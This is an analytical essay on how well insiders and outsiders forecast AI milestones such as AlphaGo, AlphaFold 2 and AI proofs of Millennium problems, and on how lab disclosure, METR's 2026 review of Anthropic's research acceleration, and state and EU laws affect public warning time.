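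People who expected even faster progress overestimated it on the same software test. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. That was a rise of 2.5 points from the starting score of 72 percent, compared with the predicted 13.

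The better forecasts for 2025 show that a group of outsiders with no access to unpublished models could predict benchmark performance roughly correctly a year ahead, and that their errors could be too high or too low. They don't prove that forecasters have learned from their earlier mistakes, because predicting a benchmark with an existing trend one year ahead is much easier than predicting a medal three years ahead.

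### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasts about harder mathematics were again far off. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In August and September of that year, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to, by given years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

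AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

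The panel's 10 percent for 2027 was nevertheless probably too high. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel's research, explains why in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland noticed the rule and answered 2 percent. His forecast for 2030, the one the 2026 results bear on, was 40 percent, twice the panel's median.

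Mayland raised his estimate most because of a claim by an insider, Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and describes that part of a forecaster's work as "a bullshit filter, essentially". Panel members who gave low figures generally ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to work on the problems.

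Hassabis's eighteen months ended in July 2026. OpenAI produced the solution two months later, so his forecast was nearly right about the date but wrong about the laboratory. But Wei, an insider at OpenAI, had said after the Olympiad, little more than a year before the company's solution, that the Millennium problems were "still very far away". He based this on how long people take to solve problems. A brilliant student needs about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem, and a research result takes perhaps 1,500 hours, while mathematicians had spent whole careers on the prize problems.

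The Riemann proof surprised people even after Navier–Stokes. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Yudkowsky saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still put a Riemann proof at 2035. If that was a median and the yearly chance was constant, the forecast implied about a 7 percent chance of a proof in the following twelve months.

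Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also shows a median of December 2035, for any Millennium problem. That figure deserves less weight because only 17 people had answered, and because the terms require an AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's joint work with Claude would not meet those terms.

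Alpöge used a model that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could not have tested it. But they did have a strong public sign, because on 6 October OpenAI had released hundreds of manuscripts that each solved a known open problem. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) says that one of them was about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström still calls the November proof a huge surprise.

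Some people outside the AI laboratories also had private information. Months before, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof he had written without AI. He says it is far from ready, but those who had seen it had a reason to think the problem might be closer to a solution than it looked.

Mathematicians had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so only the date of the proof was a surprise. But many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size, to be 2, and OpenAI's result was that it is 9/4. Their mistake about the mathematics is little evidence of how soon they expected a machine to settle the question.

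### Promises that ran late

Insiders have also been far too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the company's self-driving cars within five years. The panel's organisers told Mayland and the other forecasters that driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024, all of them by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Brin's prediction is hard to score because he didn't say how many people he had in mind, and a small trial would have been enough to make him right. But it was much too early as a guide to when the technology would matter to most people.

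Mayland compares a technology like the self-driving car to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected self-driving cars' share of trips to double every year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3 percent. Engineers can see how well the cars drive, but their spread also depends on factories, money and regulators in each city. Working at the laboratory gives someone little advantage in forecasting those factors. Go was unusual in this respect because once AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol, all that remained was to arrange a match.

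Some game milestones have also taken longer than expected. In November 2019 a Metaculus user posted *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), about a fast strategy game that DeepMind had been working on. When the question closed four years later, 154 people had made forecasts and no AI had met its terms. That may reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of ability. Similarly, some forecasters backed Alphabet to win the 2022 round of CASP, which it did not enter. Somebody inside the laboratory would have known whether it was still trying, which is a large advantage in forecasting a question like this one.

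OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and says it met it. That is better evidence of what the company was working towards than of how well it can predict, because OpenAI also decided how much money and how many people to put behind the goal, and "intern" has no agreed passing mark. An Olympiad medal does have one, and in Google DeepMind's case people outside the company did the grading.

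### Are insiders better forecasters?

If working in the industry made people better at judging the future of AI in general, their forecasts should at least differ from everyone else's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic differences between industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists among 339 experts. The industry group includes technical staff at leading AI companies, but also people with no access to an unreleased model, so this is an imperfect test of insiders in the strict sense. The groups could also differ in accuracy despite making similar forecasts, which will become clear only as more questions resolve.

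Laboratory heads expect much faster progress than the panel does. According to Murphy and colleagues, they predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average panel member gave a 23 percent chance to the "rapid" scenario, the closest to those predictions, and 28 percent to a near-plateau. The panel's forecasts for the Millennium problems were much too slow, which is some evidence for the laboratory heads' view, but an AI that can produce a mathematical proof is still far from one that can do everything.

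Older evidence gives no reason to defer to experts on such long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

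Insiders forecast better on their own projects, and they made their best forecasts before the work was finished. Hassabis told an audience in February 2015 roughly when a program would beat the best Go players, and in January 2025 roughly when a Millennium problem would be solved. Both times, his laboratory was already working on the problem. Wei was asked about a problem that, as far as he said, he wasn't working on, and his forecast was no better than that of the Clay Institute's president.

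Outsiders hear such forecasts from people who have something to sell. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital recalls that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched to the firm in 2021, his slides included Olympiad gold as a goal, which seemed very far off to her. People retell that story because the goal was met, but they rarely hear about the goals other companies pitched and missed, and without those nobody can work out how often such pitches are right.

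After a success, the incentive reverses, and labs benefit from stressing how little other people expected. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noam Brown reports* (2025), called the gold medal "a milestone that many considered years away". That was true of many people in 2022, but by July 2025 an AI had already solved four problems at the previous Olympiad, and traders on Manifold had thought gold more likely than not. DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo came a decade early also relied on old forecasts.

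An outsider can still learn from a biased claim by asking how much more often the speaker would make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a chief executive would announce that a breakthrough was near 90 percent of the time when it was, and 45 percent of the time when it wasn't. The announcement then doubles the odds, which raises a 20 percent chance to 33 percent. If Hassabis's statement were the only reason Mayland's forecast was 40 percent and the panel's was 20, Mayland would have been treating the statement as about 2.7 times more likely if a solution was coming by 2030 than if it wasn't. If a speaker announced breakthroughs every year regardless, the ratio would be one, and the announcement shouldn't change the forecast.

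## How much warning did outsiders have, and what could lengthen it?

Warning time depends on which sign starts the count and which event ends it. In the table, the count for AlphaGo ends with its first game against Lee Sedol, on 9 March 2016, and the count for AlphaFold ends with the announcement of AlphaFold 2, on 30 November 2020.

| Sign | Date | Time before the event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
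| **Go** | | | |
| DeepMind's first Go paper | December 2014 | About 15 months | Anyone |
| Hassabis's talk in Cambridge | 19 February 2015 | 384 days | His audience and readers of a Go forum |
| End of the private match with Fan Hui | 9 October 2015 | 152 days | DeepMind, Fan Hui and the referee |
| Announcement of that match | 27 January 2016 | 42 days | Anyone |
| **Proteins** | | | |
| First AlphaFold's win at CASP | December 2018 | About 24 months | Anyone |
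| AlphaFold 2's blind predictions | May to July 2020 | 4 to 7 months | DeepMind, and CASP's organisers and assessors |
| Announcement of the result | 30 November 2020 | None | Anyone |
| Paper and code | July 2021 | About 7½ months after | Anyone |

The earliest signs gave outsiders the least reason to expect a result soon. The December 2014 paper gave them reason to shorten a ten-year forecast, but hardly enough to predict a result in 2016. Hassabis predicted 2016 two months later, but the Go forum had only a second-hand report of his prediction, with no supporting evidence.

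The announcement of the Fan Hui match was the first strong public evidence that a program might beat Lee. Counting from then, outsiders had six weeks' warning, and the games they could study came from an older, weaker version of the program. For proteins, the 2018 result gave them good reason to expect faster progress, but they had no reason to expect a median score above 90 in 2020 until rumours spread in the last few days before the results.

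DeepMind could have given outsiders at most 110 more days of warning about AlphaGo by announcing the Fan Hui result at once. A journal had the paper for the last 77 of those days, so most of the delay came from ordinary scientific publishing. DeepMind could have added more warning for proteins, because its first test on about 50 published structures probably came some 13 months before the announcement.

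For someone who cares about when other people can use a capability, the warning period runs until that later date. Biologists could not run AlphaFold 2 themselves until July 2021, so the announcement gave them more than seven months to prepare.

### What governments did with the warning

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game of the AlphaGo match in Seoul, South Korean President Park Geun-hye promised one trillion won for artificial intelligence by 2020, or about 870 million US dollars at the April exchange rate. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that Korea was lucky to have learned the importance of AI "before it is too late" thanks to the "AlphaGo shock". A *Nature* report, quoted on the technology site Slashdot, describes public alarm and headlines about the country falling behind.

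Herald K's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes the meeting where Park spoke as hastily arranged. She also announced there a council of about 20 experts and officials to reform research policy. The next month, the technology ministry promised 100 billion won ($87.2 million) for supercomputers, according to FKCCI's *S Korea to invest 100 bln won in supercomputers*.

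Some of these plans probably predated the match. Gizmodo notes that a new research institute, which Samsung and LG would help fund, was reportedly already being planned. But the economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it then became a popular catchphrase.

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The plan aimed to grow the country's core AI industry to more than one trillion yuan by 2030, whereas the Korean sum was a budget. The timing suggests that AlphaGo influenced the plan, but a plan covering a whole economy has many causes.

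The Korean case shows that a credible warning does not always lead to action. Officials in Seoul could have read about Fan Hui's defeat on 27 January, 50 days before Park's speech, but the government committed a trillion won only after Lee Sedol lost on television. Earlier disclosure by DeepMind would have helped only people who were ready to act on a technical result.

### Letting outsiders in

A laboratory can warn outsiders sooner by letting a few of them examine its unpublished work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined such work at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the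 use of AI.

METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about two times faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

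Faster progress gives outsiders less warning, and the later they learn of the change, the less warning they have. Suppose a capability is 24 months away, and then the pace doubles, so it is only 12 months away. Outsiders who learn of the change six months later have six months left instead of the 18 they expected.

Outsiders can check only part of this finding. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. For the part they can't check, outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR.

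There are reasons to trust METR's work and some reasons for caution. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

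Some of what METR reported was already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz complains that insiders had been saying loudly that progress was accelerating and outsiders had discounted it, much as the Go forum had discounted Hassabis's forecast. METR's main contribution may have been to make people believe a claim they had already heard.

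Outside access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private wording. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence could be accurate and still leave readers less worried than the people who wrote it were.

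That document also concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, outsiders learned of it 113 days later, which is almost exactly how long it took them to learn of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

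Internal evidence can also be poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found a small sample, coarse questions and one missing answer that the company had counted as a "no". It asked for indicators that would change earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes an easier request, that the company publish the survey question, how long people spent answering, and precisely what its leaders believe, even if it has to redact some of the reasons. From a published survey of the AlphaGo team before the Seoul match, outsiders would have learned of the "amazing spread" that Silver remembers, and that the people with the most information did not regard the result as settled.

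A team like METR's would have helped a great deal in both historical cases. In eleven weeks at DeepMind in the autumn of 2015, it would have seen the Fan Hui match and the ratings of successive versions of AlphaGo, and on a visit in late 2019 it would have seen the tests on recent proteins. But somebody would have had to choose to look. METR went to Anthropic because it was worried about automated research, and in 2015 few people had a comparable reason to inspect a Go program.

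Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has narrower access. Chris Elmore, answering an MP for the Foreign Office on 3 December 2026, said the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before companies deploy them (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Such a test can come late if a company has already used the model internally for months. AlphaGo had no customers before it played Lee, so a rule based on deployment might never have applied to it.

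### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, does apply to models that a company uses only internally. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing.

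The public does not see those summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. A company has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, which means making it available to a third party. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A company that has doubled its rate of progress does not have to report this unless it bears on such a risk.

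New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same size thresholds as California's law and requires the same three-monthly summaries. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that companies have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's new oversight office may also share the internal-use summaries with other government agencies. California's law lists incident reports and staff disclosures among the documents officials may share, but not these summaries.

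Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training, and it may learn this before training ends. But the EU's AI Act mainly covers models placed on the market. Its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for a safety report before a model goes on the market.

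None of these rules would have covered AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2. Neither was a general-purpose model, and neither posed a risk of the kind that the American laws define. They were also far too small. Even AlphaGo Zero's training, at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, came to only

$$1{,}700 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

or nearly 700 times below the American threshold.

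The timetables would have worked better than the definitions. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result private for 110 days, so at least one quarterly report would have fallen within that period, whatever the schedule's starting date. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 30 percent chance of doing so. For AlphaFold 2, officials would have received about four quarterly reports in the 13 months before the announcement. The reports would have warned officials, but not biologists or Go players.

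SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees responsible for handling serious safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions could expose a danger that managers want to hide. They would not have given outsiders more warning in 2015 or 2020, because nobody at DeepMind had a danger or an offence to report, and they do not protect a researcher for saying that a breakthrough is a year away.

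### Public trends and stated assumptions

Outsiders can also measure progress for themselves. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method called item response theory. In its usual form, the expected score of model *m* on test *b* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The method works much like an Elo rating in which the opponents are tests. Because the formula includes each test's difficulty, Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests and extend a single trend as old tests become too easy.

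A test that is too easy barely distinguishes between strong models. If *a* is 0.1, a model 50 points above the test's difficulty scores 99.3 percent and one 60 points above scores 99.8 percent, so a real gain of ten points raises the score by less than one percentage point. METR cited this saturation as one reason to doubt its own estimate.

The index is more seriously limited as a warning tool because Epoch AI can score only the models it can test or has results for. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear when Anthropic's unreleased models were added to the graph.

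Those points came from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the group, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Using it, METR found growth 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. An outsider with only the public trend could have suspected an acceleration but would have had trouble showing it.

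In 2015, handicap games and server ranks were a good public measure of how strong Go programs were, but they missed AlphaGo's progress because DeepMind did not enter it. CASP worked better because DeepMind took part, but it was held only every two years. An extra round in early 2020 would have shown nearly all of the improvement, though one in mid-2019 might have shown little because AlphaFold 2 was probably still struggling to beat the first AlphaFold. CASP could also have given about three months' more warning, without harming the science, by releasing scores in August, when the assessors were already discussing the mysterious group 427.

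Forecasters need less information from the laboratory when they make a conditional forecast, because the forecast states what effort it assumes. The specialists at Champandard's gathering had named the right condition, but they did not know that Google had met it. DeepMind could have told them that it had 15 to 20 people on the problem without revealing how the program worked. Knowing this might have moved their forecasts by years.

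The same information would have helped less with proteins. AlQuraishi's published forecast implied a free-modelling score of about 75 in 2020. If DeepMind had said in early 2019 that it was keeping its team on the problem, he could have assumed another gain as large as the last one and forecast 78.5. AlphaFold 2 scored about 85 on the hardest proteins. Knowing that the team was staying would therefore have closed roughly a third of the gap. The rest came from ideas that outsiders could not have inferred from the team's size.

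### What disclosure costs

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland refused for those reasons to give a parliamentary committee the full text. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

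The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, 4 December, that her reasoning strengthened concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, since secrets can be shared with a committee without being published. That seems right, but committee members who have read a confidential report can't show the evidence to the public either, so everyone else would still have to take somebody's word for it.

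Laboratories have reason to worry that announcing a result early will help rivals. The announcement of AlphaFold 2 helped Baker's group to release RoseTTAFold within about eight months. An announcement in late 2019 might have brought RoseTTAFold forward by many months. Such a speedup would have been beneficial for protein structures but would be harmful for a dangerous capability. Suppose a laboratory reveals a result 12 months before it plans to release it, and a rival uses the hint to release its own version after eight months. Outsiders get eight months' warning instead of none, but the capability arrives four months sooner.

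Then there are false alarms. If preparing for a capability costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when it does arrive, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of arrival *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

When the loss a warning could prevent is ten times the cost *C* of acting on it, a 10 percent chance that the warning is right is enough to justify acting. If only one warning in four proves right, acting on all four costs 4*C* and saves 10*C*. That gain is lost if officials stop listening after the second false alarm and ignore the correct warning. This gives laboratories a reason to attach probabilities to their warnings and keep a public record of the ones that failed.

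By this test, outsiders had a usable warning about Go before DeepMind announced anything. The Metaculus question opened on 22 December 2015, 78 days before the first game in Seoul, and forecasters soon gave about a 30 percent chance that a program would beat a professional in 2016. That estimate was too low, but it was high enough that anyone who stood to lose more than about three times the cost of preparing had reason to prepare.
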